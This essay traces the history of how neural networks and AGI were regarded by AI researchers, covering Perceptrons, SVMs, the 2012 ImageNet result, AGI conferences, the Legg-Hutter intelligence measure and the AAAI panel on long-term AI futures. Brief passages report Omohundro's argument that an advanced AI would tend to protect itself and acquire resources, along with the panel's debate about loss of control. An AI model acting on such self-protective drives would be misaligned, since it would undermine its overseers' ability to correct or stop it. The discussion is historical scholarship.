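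Many readers took the book as proof that all neural networks were a dead end. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, rejected that reading, pointing out that more than half the book was about what perceptrons could do. He also admitted to "some hostility" and to wanting to stop money and effort from going into what he considered misguided practical uses of networks. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block had replied to the book in 1970 that people cannot judge parity at a glance either, and that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the finished structure.

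The book was only one reason researchers left neural networks. By the time it came out, Bernard Widrow's group had moved on to adaptive filters and antennas, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had run out of money for networks and switched to a robot based on symbolic AI. Rosenblatt kept working on networks until his death in 1971 but never attracted the large sums that ARPA was giving to symbolic AI. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR and still defended him decades later, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been "pointless" with the hardware of the time.

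In a later article, Olazaran attributed the official verdict against networks to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and authority. He makes a good case that nothing in *Perceptrons* settled the question of networks with many layers. But he assumed from the start that one side's technical superiority can never explain how a scientific controversy ends, so he was bound to find a social explanation. His own evidence shows three separate groups stuck on the same technical problem, which seems a good reason for some of them to leave.

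Minsky and his allies were open about wanting to build intelligent machines, so it would also be odd to read this episode as a rejection of human-level AI. They favored a different approach from Rosenblatt's and were competing with him for funding. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though he denied having said it.

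### Proofs and guarantees

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at a network's output to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts every connection slightly. This made it practical to train networks with several layers. Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM describes an early success at Bell Labs, whose digit-reading networks went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. By then, though, many machine learning researchers were turning to methods with better theory behind them.

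One kind of theoretical guarantee limits how much worse a program will do on new examples than on the ones it learned from. In the simplest version, the program picks one of *M* possible rules after seeing *n* examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples will be within √((ln *M* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*n*) of its error rate on those *n* examples. With 1,000 possible rules, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is less than one percentage point.

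A network with a million connections, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. For that network, the same formula allows a gap of more than 1,300 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The network might still work very well on new examples, but this kind of theory gave no reason to expect that.

Support vector machines (SVMs), which became popular in the 1990s, appeared much stronger in theory than neural networks. An SVM separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Theorists could bound its error on new examples using the width of the margin instead of the number of adjustable parameters.

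Training an SVM is also a convex problem. A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points, so its graph is shaped like a bowl. For an SVM, the function measures the program's error plus a penalty for a narrow margin. A program that keeps moving downhill reaches the best possible answer, because the bowl has no shallower dips where it could get stuck.

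Networks with hidden units (units between the input and the output) are different. A network with ten of them, each applying the S-shaped function tanh, computes exactly the same thing if the units swap places along with their connections. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Because tanh(−*a*) = −tanh(*a*), reversing the sign of every connection into and out of a unit also makes no difference, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations for each order. So a good setting normally belongs to a family of 10! × 2¹⁰ equivalent ones, or about 3.7 billion.

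The midpoint between two good settings of a neural network's weights is usually bad. *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* (Yann LeCun, 2007) illustrates non-convex training with a network that has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and that must return 0.5 for 0.5 and −0.5 for −0.5. If the network's output is *v* tanh(*wx*), setting *w* to 1 and *v* to about 1.082 gives the right answers, as does setting them to −1 and −1.082. Halfway between these settings, both weights are zero, and the network returns zero for every input. If the problem were convex, the midpoint between two perfect settings would also be perfect.

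LeCun, who had helped build the Bell Labs system, pointed out that the equivalent settings do no harm, because it doesn't matter which of them training finds. The danger is a local minimum that is not a copy of a good solution. He reported that large networks gave very consistent results anyway, but he had no proof that they always would. Three years later, LeCun (2010) still described backpropagation as working well on some networks "for reasons that are not well understood theoretically".

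LeCun did not think this excused his colleagues. In 2007 he wrote that the NIPS community was suffering from "an acute convexivitis epidemic", and that "when empirical evidence and theory disagree, the theory is wrong". He also argued that an SVM amounts to a shallow network with a very large first layer, which can approximate anything in principle but may have to be impractically large. To argue for depth he used the example of parity, which had been part of the case against perceptrons. A deep circuit can compute the parity of 20 inputs with 19 exclusive-or gates arranged in a tree, while a two-layer formula that lists the cases one by one must list 2¹⁹ = 524,288 of them.

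Not everyone preferred convex methods. By LeCun's own account, ICML gave its 2006 best paper award to Ronan Collobert, Léon Bottou and Jason Weston for work on trading convexity for efficiency. The preference can also be explained without an AI winter, since people with mathematical training tend to like theorems, and a method with one reliable answer is easier for others to use and check.

### Scores on benchmarks

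Machine learning researchers also judged methods by benchmark scores, and on these networks had a strong case, though slightly weaker than their supporters suggested. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, reported the best result yet on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their convolutional network, which looks for the same small features all over an image, misread 0.4% of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 0.6% for the best SVM they considered.

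Much of the improvement came from the training data. Simard and colleagues had stretched and warped the training digits to imitate the wobble of a human hand, which gave the network many more examples to learn from. When they used only simpler distortions like those in the SVM's training data, such as shifting and slanting, their convolutional network also misread 0.6%. A reviewer could reasonably have concluded that extra data mattered more than the choice of method.

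LeCun got more striking results on a harder task, recognising toys in stereo photographs with cluttered backgrounds. An SVM got 43.3% of the test images wrong and a convolutional network only 7.8%. When he removed the network's last layer and trained an SVM on the features the remaining layers had learned, the error fell to 5.9%. The SVM could classify well if a person or another system first found useful features for it. This was good evidence for networks five years before most of the field was persuaded, although LeCun's own group had made the data set.

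Some of the resistance came from doubt that anyone else could repeat such results. Simard and colleagues wrote that people thought training networks took "arcane black magic", and LeCun devoted a slide to denying that "only Yann can do it". He cited a programmer who had published a working version on a website for software developers.

### What the rejections show

The best early evidence of a penalty for neural network papers comes from the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS). Simard and colleagues reported that the organisers pointed out in 2000 that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was negatively correlated with acceptance, while "support vector machines" was positively correlated with it. Simard and colleagues gave no figures, and the correlation could mean that reviewers disliked the topic or that the strongest researchers had moved on to others.

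Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal remembers reviewers being prejudiced against neural networks. In an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, he says that in the late 1990s and early 2000s he had to pressure his students to work on networks, because they feared that reviewers would reject their papers. He says such rejections happened "quite a bit", for reasons such as "We don't do neural nets anymore." If he remembers correctly, this was a reputational penalty in the full sense, because reviewers objected to the topic itself and students considered that objection when choosing what to work on.

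The reason for the most famous rejection is less clear. In 2007 supporters of deep learning held their own session alongside NIPS, on the afternoon before the workshops began. A reader commenting on the blog post *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days* asked why the organisers had turned down a proposal for an official workshop. The explanation in the post itself was that there were too many interesting workshops to fit into two days. NIPS advertised the session on its *Neuro-Thursday* page. Both the session and the bus to the workshops afterwards were free.

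Other subjects got this treatment too. Braun (2008) recalls that NIPS left a workshop on open-source software off its programme in 2005, that the workshop ran as a satellite event a day early, and that it got an official place the next year. NIPS had also published work on deep networks in 2006 by Bengio's group, included in the reading list *Relevant literature*, and by LeCun's group, listed among LeCun's papers in *Learning a Deep Hierarchy of Sparse and Invariant Features* (LeCun, 2007). The organisers are very unlikely to have been trying to suppress deep learning, since Hinton taught an official tutorial on it in the same week in 2007 (*2007 NIPS Tutorial*, 2007).

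LeCun had a worse time with computer vision researchers. In early 2012 he wrote to the programme chairs of CVPR, the leading vision conference, to withdraw a paper on labelling the parts of a scene, saying the reviews were so ridiculous that he could not answer them without insulting the reviewers. He acknowledged that area chairs, the senior members who oversee reviewers, had rescued quite a few of his earlier papers. ICML accepted the paper that year. One angry letter is weak evidence of general bias, especially since reviewers at good conferences disagree so much, but LeCun was describing years of similar reviews.

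Hinton gives a different explanation in the interview that Deep Dojo quotes. He says that in the 1990s other methods were easier for beginners and "did as well or better than neural nets on many problems". LeCun agrees about vision, where data sets often had only a few thousand examples. Convolutional networks learned these perfectly but failed on new images, so they did much worse than the usual vision systems. On this account, many of the reviewers who preferred other methods were right about the results available at the time.

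### The 2012 ImageNet result

Opinion had begun to change before 2012. ICML hosted a workshop on learning layers of features in 2009, and NIPS held an official workshop called *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning* in 2010. The NIPS workshop returned in 2011 with "critiques of deep learning" among its listed topics. Hinton and two graduate students had also matched, within months, a speech recognition system that Microsoft had spent more than a decade developing.

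It was still reasonable to doubt deep learning. In 2010 Adam Coates, Honglak Lee and Andrew Ng showed that a large enough single layer of learned features could beat deeper systems on two of the deep learning community's favourite image benchmarks. The blog post *NIPS 2010* (2010) called their paper "The Deep Learning Killer".

In 2012, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered the ImageNet competition, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. Their entry, AlexNet, was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best team's entry. This was a very large margin in a contest where teams had spent years refining specialised methods.

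AlexNet was a deep convolutional network trained by backpropagation, so its basic design dated from the 1980s. It used several newer techniques, but the larger changes were in data and computing power. Krizhevsky trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics processors for five or six days. Although nobody had proved that training would avoid bad solutions, the result persuaded people, and within about three years vision researchers found it hard to publish a paper that did not compare its method with a convolutional network.

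This speed counts against the idea that reviewers were protecting a dogma. Groupthink would probably have led researchers to explain the result away, but most vision researchers changed their methods. They might have done so sooner if they had taken LeCun's work with photographs of toys more seriously. However, a reviewer in 2003 could not have run AlexNet on the hardware of the time. Simard and colleagues already attributed some of their success to hardware about thirty times faster than what was available eight years earlier.

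This story is told by the people who won. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and they have credited the revival of deep networks around 2006 to a group of researchers, including themselves, that a Canadian institute brought together. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who ran a rival laboratory in Switzerland, objects in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* that many others had been using deep networks for decades. Both sides agree that networks were neglected, but they disagree about who deserves credit for persisting, and that credit is greater if the neglect was worse.

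Accounts of unfair reviews also suffer from selection bias. Reviewers have turned against many methods over the years, and most of those methods never came back, but interviewers rarely ask the supporters of failed methods about their reviews. If reviewers reject a hundred unpromising approaches and one later turns out to be excellent, its inventors will have a story about closed-minded reviewers, even though the reviewers were right about the other 99.

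### From a method to a goal

This history gives some support to the claim that machine learning researchers punished talk of AGI. It shows that they could hold a topic against a paper, if Bengio's memory is accurate, and that students noticed and adjusted. The people who suffered were also unusually open about wanting to build AI. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) began by naming perception, reasoning and intelligent control as long-term goals of machine learning. Bengio says he criticised the rival methods because they would not work for the ambitious problems he cared about.

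But nobody is on record complaining that reviewers objected to this ambition. They objected to neural networks because these were out of fashion, hard to train and poorly understood. Bengio and LeCun put "towards AI" in a title, and the announcement of the 2007 session on the NIPS website listed vision and language among "AI-level tasks". Apparently nobody at NIPS thought the phrase would embarrass the conference. It falls well short of predicting a machine that can do everything people do, but it suggests that researchers could mention the larger goal as long as they had an algorithm to go with it.

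Test results can also restore a method's reputation in a way that they can't restore a goal's. LeCun could run a neural network and an SVM on the same photographs and count the mistakes, and in 2012 a public competition compared methods this way on a scale that was hard to ignore. Nobody held such a contest for AGI, so its supporters had no comparable way to win over a sceptical reviewer.

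## AGI researchers start their own conferences, 2004 to 2010

The closest thing to a contest for AGI in the 2000s was a test that Nils Nilsson proposed in a 2005 essay in AAAI's magazine, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" Nilsson had directed the Stanford Research Institute's robot project, then chaired Stanford's computer science department and served as president of AAAI. He argued that a machine with real human-level intelligence could do most of the jobs people do for pay, and that AI researchers should make this their goal.

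### A test based on jobs

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested judging machines by whether they could pass for a person in typed conversation. Nilsson wanted to replace this with an "employment test". *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010) explained that researchers could measure progress by the fraction of all paid human jobs, from unskilled labour to management, that machines do acceptably. For a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), Nilsson took examples from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, including roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor.

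Nilsson proposed building one general system, rather than a separate program for each job. It would have a limited but substantial set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and people would train it for particular jobs much as they train new employees. Turing had similarly suggested in 1950 that researchers write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. Nilsson liked a set of milestones from Rodney Brooks: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He expected them to be very hard to reach.

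The employment test set a clear goal for researchers but was a poor measure of their progress. In 2005 a general, educable system would have scored close to zero, and it could have improved for years before anyone wanted to hire it. Narrow automation could also raise the score, so a company that built a better dishwashing machine might have raised it more than a laboratory whose robot had learned to recognise a cup.

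Some researchers also had reasoned objections to the goal itself. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, pointed out that programs already outperformed people at many things, and that aircraft fly without imitating birds. They added that "there is no shortage of humans". Nilsson disagreed, but neither side treated the other as foolish. He replied that employers would always want machines that cost less than people, and that scientists would keep building models of the brain to understand it.

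### The complaint about respectability

Nilsson also thought that many of his colleagues avoided the goal because they wanted to stay respectable. His complaint is best known from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Santilli reproduces on a personal website. Nilsson says that concern for respectability has had "a stultifying effect" on some AI researchers. He hears them say that critics used to find AI showy, but the field has now made solid progress, so "let us not risk losing our respectability". As a result, he says, more of them work on "weak AI", which helps people think, and fewer on "strong AI", which aims to mechanise human-level intelligence.

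These colleagues are proud of the field's progress, whereas Sutskever remembers researchers so pessimistic that they admired any progress at all. The colleagues are also protecting their shared respectability. If one researcher's grand claims can damage it, the others have a reason to discourage that researcher, even in private. This could explain how the restraint that Drew McDermott recommended in 1984 for talking to outsiders spread to what researchers told each other.

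The passage gives no date for Nilsson's remark, but the remark closely matches his argument in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) that AI researchers had moved from programs with general problem-solving ability to "performance programs", which are good at one specialised thing. If the remark dates from that period, Nilsson was describing the AI winter, not the 2000s. In 1995 he believed the field was about to turn back towards general programs that would use the specialised ones as tools. In 2008 he told a Stanford audience that "little work" was being done toward human-level AI, and asked why.

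In his history of the field, Nilsson wrote that during the AI winter many researchers turned to more modest goals and "one heard fewer brave predictions". Companies and government agencies preferred to pay for better databases, networks and user interfaces, with a little AI added where it helped. This insider's account supports the claim that failed promises made researchers less ambitious, although money may have mattered as much as embarrassment.

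Nilsson gave a more generous explanation in *Routes to the Summit*, an undated summary of a talk from around 2006. He compared AI researchers to climbers trying to reach an unconquered peak. Some gave up when the route became difficult, saying it was nobler to use their equipment to help people along the way. Others "detoured into green valleys" because their new methods were so useful in biology, business and defence, a reason for leaving that doesn't depend on fear of anyone's opinion.

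Bostrom says that Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Patrick Winston, who had all led major AI laboratories, had much the same complaint as Nilsson. None of them needed to worry about getting a job, so their complaints fit the idea that a reputational penalty kept less secure researchers quiet. The complaints fit less well with the idea that living through an AI winter made researchers dismissive of AGI, since all three had lived through one. Or the three may simply have kept the ambitions they formed in the 1950s and 1960s, while younger researchers had joined a field with different ones.

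### A new name and a separate conference

In October 2004 AAAI held a symposium on the subject, called "Achieving Human-Level Intelligence through Integrated Systems and Research", organised by Winston and Nicholas Cassimatis. AAAI's symposia are small meetings separate from its main conference, so researchers could attend one without getting an ambitious paper past the main conference's reviewers.

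Other researchers wanted a new name for the goal, because "AI" had come to mean mostly narrow work. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that could match or surpass the human brain and replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. Few people noticed the phrase. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, needed a title for a collection of papers on general machine intelligence. Shane Legg, who had worked for him at a start-up called Webmind, independently suggested the same phrase. The book came out in 2007, and people kept using the name.

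Goertzel's Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute held a workshop near Washington in 2006. The first conference on artificial general intelligence met at the University of Memphis in March 2008, and it became an annual event.

The new conference gave people who wanted to build AGI somewhere to present work that would not be rejected for its subject. It probably did little for their careers, since hiring committees counted papers at the major conferences. It also meant that reviewers at NIPS and ICML saw fewer AGI papers, because some went to Memphis instead, and a reviewer who never received a competent one had no reason to change their mind about the topic.

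The AGI researchers also had close ties to a movement that many scientists found ridiculous. Goertzel was director of research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit. The "singularity" is a point at which machines begin to improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Nilsson, writing at the time, noted that the idea had "provoked much derision" and called some forecasts by its best-known promoter, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, "rather outlandish". But the derision he reported was aimed at the singularity, and he described Goertzel's institute without mockery.

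Much of the public discussion of AGI took place outside research. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the bet. People who followed AGI mainly through stories like this could easily have thought it was a hobby for wealthy futurists.

The Memphis conference also included work on AI risk. Steve Omohundro argued there that a sufficiently advanced AI system, whatever its goal, would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both would help it succeed. Nilsson considered these worries valid but doubted that people could agree on which human values to build into AI systems, since their differences over values often lead to wars.

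### A formula for intelligence

One of the objections to AGI was that nobody could say exactly what it was. Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, tried to solve this problem in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with a definition that applies to any agent, whether it is a person, an animal or a program:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent is π. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward, such as a maze or a game of chess. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with the total reward in each limited to 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. An agent that does well in many environments therefore gets a high score.

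K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. It is low for simple environments and high for complicated ones. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

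Suppose there are only three environments, which need 3, 5 and 10 bits to describe. One agent collects 0.9 of the available reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third. Its score is 0.9/8 + 0.9/32 + 0, or about 0.141. A second agent collects 0.5 in each of the simpler environments and the full reward in the hardest. Its score is 0.5/8 + 0.5/32 + 1/1,024, or about 0.079. The full reward in the hardest environment adds less than 0.001 to the second agent's score.

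Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because of Occam's razor, the principle that when several hypotheses fit the evidence, people should prefer the simplest. An intelligent agent should expect simple patterns before complicated ones, so their measure gives higher scores to agents that do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports a definition based on decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

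The weighting also makes the measure different from Nilsson's. A program that simulated a law office in detail would be enormous, so being a good paralegal would add practically nothing to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter could answer that an agent able to learn everything it could from simple environments would probably learn the law too. That may be true, but the score would not directly measure whether it had.

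The greatest practical difficulty is that nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Suppose a program could. Someone could then write a second program that uses it to search for an environment with a K above a million bits, and then generates that environment. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would generate an environment that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

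K also depends on the programming language. In a language with a very short built-in command for chess, chess counts as one of the simplest environments. Changing the language changes any environment's K by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could be thousands of bits, and each bit doubles or halves its weight. Two people using different languages could therefore rank the same agents differently.

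*Universal Intelligence* says that a definition should ideally be "practically realisable as an effective intelligence test", but its own measure does not meet that standard. Four years later, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged that building a practical test from it was "not straightforward". They estimated the score by trying agents on a random sample of short programs. They also recognised that without a more precise definition, people trying to build generally intelligent machines would have no reliable way to measure progress, which was the problem the measure was meant to solve.

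There is little sign that sceptics accepted the measure. Machine learning researchers in the 2000s respected theory, but the theory behind support vector machines came with a method they could run on their own data. Legg and Hutter's measure grew out of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that would get the best possible score but that no computer can run. The measure defined perfect performance without showing researchers how to improve the programs they had. Not all AGI researchers adopted it either. A group of them who later met to plan a common roadmap chose Nilsson's goal of doing people's jobs, because they thought human intelligence too varied for any detailed system of measurement.

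By 2007 AGI had a precise mathematical theory, but its reputation doesn't seem to have improved much. This weakens the idea that AGI was disreputable because it lacked a theory.

### DeepMind and the "lunatic fringe"

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, and Mustafa Suleyman. By their own accounts, the founders told investors openly in their business plan that they meant to build AGI. They often said they would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. OpenAI launched with a similar goal in 2015.

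In a 2020 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Legg said that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe", and that people at conferences still rolled their eyes at the subject when DeepMind began. He has also described colleagues walking away when he raised it.

Like the neural network pioneers, Legg was looking back after succeeding. Google had bought the company, and its program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players. He also gave no names or numbers, and an eye-roll is hard to interpret. His listeners may have objected to the topic, to how soon he expected AGI, or to a new company with no results promising to build it. Still, he was describing what happened at conferences, and his account fits the derision that Nilsson recorded at the time.

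The founders were also open about their aim with other researchers. Legg's 2011 paper with Joel Veness lists his DeepMind address and begins with the problem of defining intelligence in "strong" AI. If there was a penalty for writing this way, it did not stop him, perhaps partly because such penalties work mainly through hiring committees and reviewers, and a company with its own investors needs neither. A young academic with the same beliefs would have risked much more by writing that opening.

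DeepMind won over many machine learning researchers with a benchmark. At a NIPS workshop in 2013, its researchers showed that one network design could learn to play seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen. This was in the spirit of Legg and Hutter's definition, since a single agent had to do well in several environments, but anyone could calculate the Atari scores.

### How silence can feed itself

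When serious researchers avoid a topic, the people who still discuss it make a worse impression on average, which gives serious researchers another reason to avoid it. Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose 150 people speak publicly about AGI, 50 of them cranks and 100 of them serious researchers. A listener who knows nothing else about a speaker should think there is a one in three chance that the speaker is a crank. Then 80 of the serious researchers stop talking about AGI because they decide it is bad for their careers. Only 20 serious researchers remain, so 71% of the speakers are now cranks. If ten of those 20 notice this and stop too, the figure rises to 83%.

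The number of cranks has not grown, and nobody has produced a new argument against AGI. The researchers who stopped talking about AGI made the topic riskier for those who continued, though each may have made a sensible decision.

The example explains how a stigma can outlast its cause. Money and students returned to AI in the early 2010s, but a researcher deciding whether to mention AGI would still have looked at who else was talking about it. The example doesn't explain why the first 80 people stopped. They might have been embarrassed by failed promises, had no results to present, or found better-paid work in one of Nilsson's green valleys.

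A separate conference could make this worse. People who attend only the major conferences don't hear the serious AGI researchers who present their work in Memphis, but they still read about the singularity in newspapers.

The process can also reverse. If the 80 silent researchers in the example begin to speak again, the share of cranks among those speaking falls back to a third, even if nobody has learned anything new about AGI. Researchers' public opinions could therefore change much faster than their private ones.

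This argument may also fail because stigma may deter people who want an easy career, leaving those who are unusually committed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the few people then seriously working on how to control a superintelligence seemed unusually able, and that if the field became fashionable it would be "flooded with mediocrities and cranks". He called this impression anecdotal, and he was describing a few people whose work he admired. Someone who followed the whole public conversation about AGI might have had the opposite impression.

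### The comparison with cold fusion

The philosopher Huw Price has described a similar process in physics. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced signs of nuclear fusion in palladium electrodes loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion normally requires enormous temperatures, so fusion on a laboratory bench might have provided cheap energy. Many groups tried to reproduce the result, and most failed. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) recounts how within months scientists saw the claims as disreputable as well as false. In 1994 the physicist David Goodstein called cold fusion "a pariah field".

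Price calls this a "reputation trap". Slashdot's *Cold Fusion and the Reputation Trap* quotes his explanation that outsiders keep away from the trap "for fear of falling in". Those already inside cannot argue their way out, because their reputations are so poor that nobody listens to their evidence. Price claimed only that scientists had stopped looking at cold fusion properly, not that it was real.

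According to a 2013 profile in *Wired*, Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, dreamed as a child of building machines that think like people, gave up when he saw the AI research of the day at university, and later discouraged his own students from trying. A field might pass a norm from one generation to the next in this way. But on this account, Ng gave up because the research disappointed him, not because he feared for his reputation. He became interested again when he came across the hypothesis that much of human intelligence comes from a single learning algorithm, so concern for his reputation does not seem to have kept him away from the subject.

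Price's critics think the doubters had good reasons. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a reply to his essay, defers to the scientific consensus and adds that nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. The gamma ray argument is about physics and doesn't depend on the reputation of cold fusion researchers.

The same defence applies to people who ignored talk of AGI. A conference visitor cannot investigate every stranger's claim that human-level AI is coming. If 71% of the people who make this claim are cranks, the visitor is right to think that any one of them probably is. This inference uses the best evidence the visitor has without investigating, and it is neither a fallacy nor groupthink.

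But the visitor could get better evidence by reading the stranger's paper. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of serious researchers write technically competent papers and only 10% of cranks do. Of the 70 remaining speakers, 18 serious researchers and five cranks would have competent papers, so a speaker with a competent paper would have only a 22% chance of being a crank. The topic's reputation was a reasonable guide to which papers to read first, but a reviewer who has the paper and still relies on its topic is ignoring better evidence.

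Fleischmann and Pons reported a specific cold fusion effect that other laboratories could look for and mostly did not find. AGI never failed a test of this kind, and human brains already prove that general intelligence is physically possible. But forecasts of AGI had failed repeatedly, and the existence of brains does not show how soon anyone could build a machine to match them.

Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, extends the argument to warnings about catastrophic risks from new technologies. Such risks are likely to be new and rare, with little data, so anyone who raises them must speculate and may look like both a doomsayer and an eccentric. Dismissing a true warning could be extremely harmful, so Price thinks scientists should be more careful about dismissing warnings than about dismissing ordinary claims. Cranks predict disasters too, so not everyone can be expected to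 investigate every prediction, but a few competent people can read the papers and tell the rest of the field which ones deserve attention. Conference reviewers already do this, but they see only the papers that researchers are willing to submit.

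## How the field answered warnings about superintelligence, 2008 to 2016

In 2008 the president of AAAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set up a panel of well-known researchers to examine alarming predictions about AI. He chaired this Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel met five years before Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* came out, so its conclusions show what leading researchers thought before the book could influence them.

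### The AAAI panel

AAAI lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, who built self-driving cars. Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Tom Dietterich were also members, and all three later publicly questioned warnings about superintelligence.

AAAI asked the panel to consider whether machines might reach or surpass human abilities, and to respond to worries that people could lose control of them. It cited the statistician I. J. Good, who had written about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. It also wanted the panel to address "the myths and potential realities" of public anxiety. A strict taboo seems unlikely, since the field's main American society had chosen to raise the subject and had asked respected people to study it. However, the word "myths" suggests that it expected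 a reassuring answer.

The members discussed these questions for several months by email and phone, then met for a weekend in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources). Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that the circumstances of the two meetings were otherwise very different. The biologists had faced sudden advances, while AI researchers openly called the pace of their progress "somewhat disappointing".

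The group that dealt with control, led by David McAllester, was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. Its members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex programs might do. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could establish how likely and how dangerous each version would be. Meanwhile, the group suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to nearer problems.

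These recommendations do not fit together very well. If nobody had defined an intelligence explosion clearly enough to estimate its likelihood, the panel had little basis for telling people that the likelihood was low. The members may have examined every version proposed so far and found none convincing, but outsiders could not check their reasoning, because Horvitz and Selman wrote of sharing "the rationale" for scientists' comfort without setting it out.

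The panel was willing to consider some speculative risks. Another of its groups discussed malicious software that might someday gather information about its victims for a long time before acting on it. The panel recommended research on this even though Horvitz and Selman knew of no one who had tried it. Presumably the panel's members could see how such software might develop from existing programs, but not how an intelligence explosion might.

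Dietterich, Mitchell and four other members also presented highlights of the discussion in an hour-long invited session at a major conference, according to the programme in IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009).

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panel's members found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Since then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. This was a reasonable response to new evidence. McAllester also wrote on his blog that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, so it seemed prudent to think about making it friendly.

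In 2014 Horvitz persuaded Stanford to host the panel's successor, which would publish a report every five years for a century. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control among 18 topics and asked how it might happen and what research would help. He thought people's anxieties needed an answer "even if they are unwarranted". He also expected that adopting useful AI too slowly, in hospitals for example, would continue to do more harm than the things people worried about.

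### Brooks and Ng

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that machines far more capable than people could be extremely hard to control, and that work on the problem should begin long before anyone could build one. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates voiced similar concerns. Many researchers therefore first encountered the argument in newspaper headlines about what celebrities feared.

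Rodney Brooks, who in 1991 had complained that researchers were retreating into subproblems, told everyone to relax. His essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014) gave technical reasons. A deep learning program could pick out videos of cats, but it did not know what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it had no goals of its own. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from a company Brooks had helped to found, perhaps acted more independently than any other robot on the market. It would circle a dirty patch until it was clean, but it could not tell a person from a chair and did not know that houses exist.

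Brooks did not think faster computers would solve this. People had been flying aircraft for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as a bird does, which took a better mathematical understanding of stalling as well as more computing power. Doug Lenat's Cyc, by then decades old, still lacked a simple understanding of the world. Brooks expected AI that could be malevolent to take centuries, and thought that with spectacular luck researchers might give a machine "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years.

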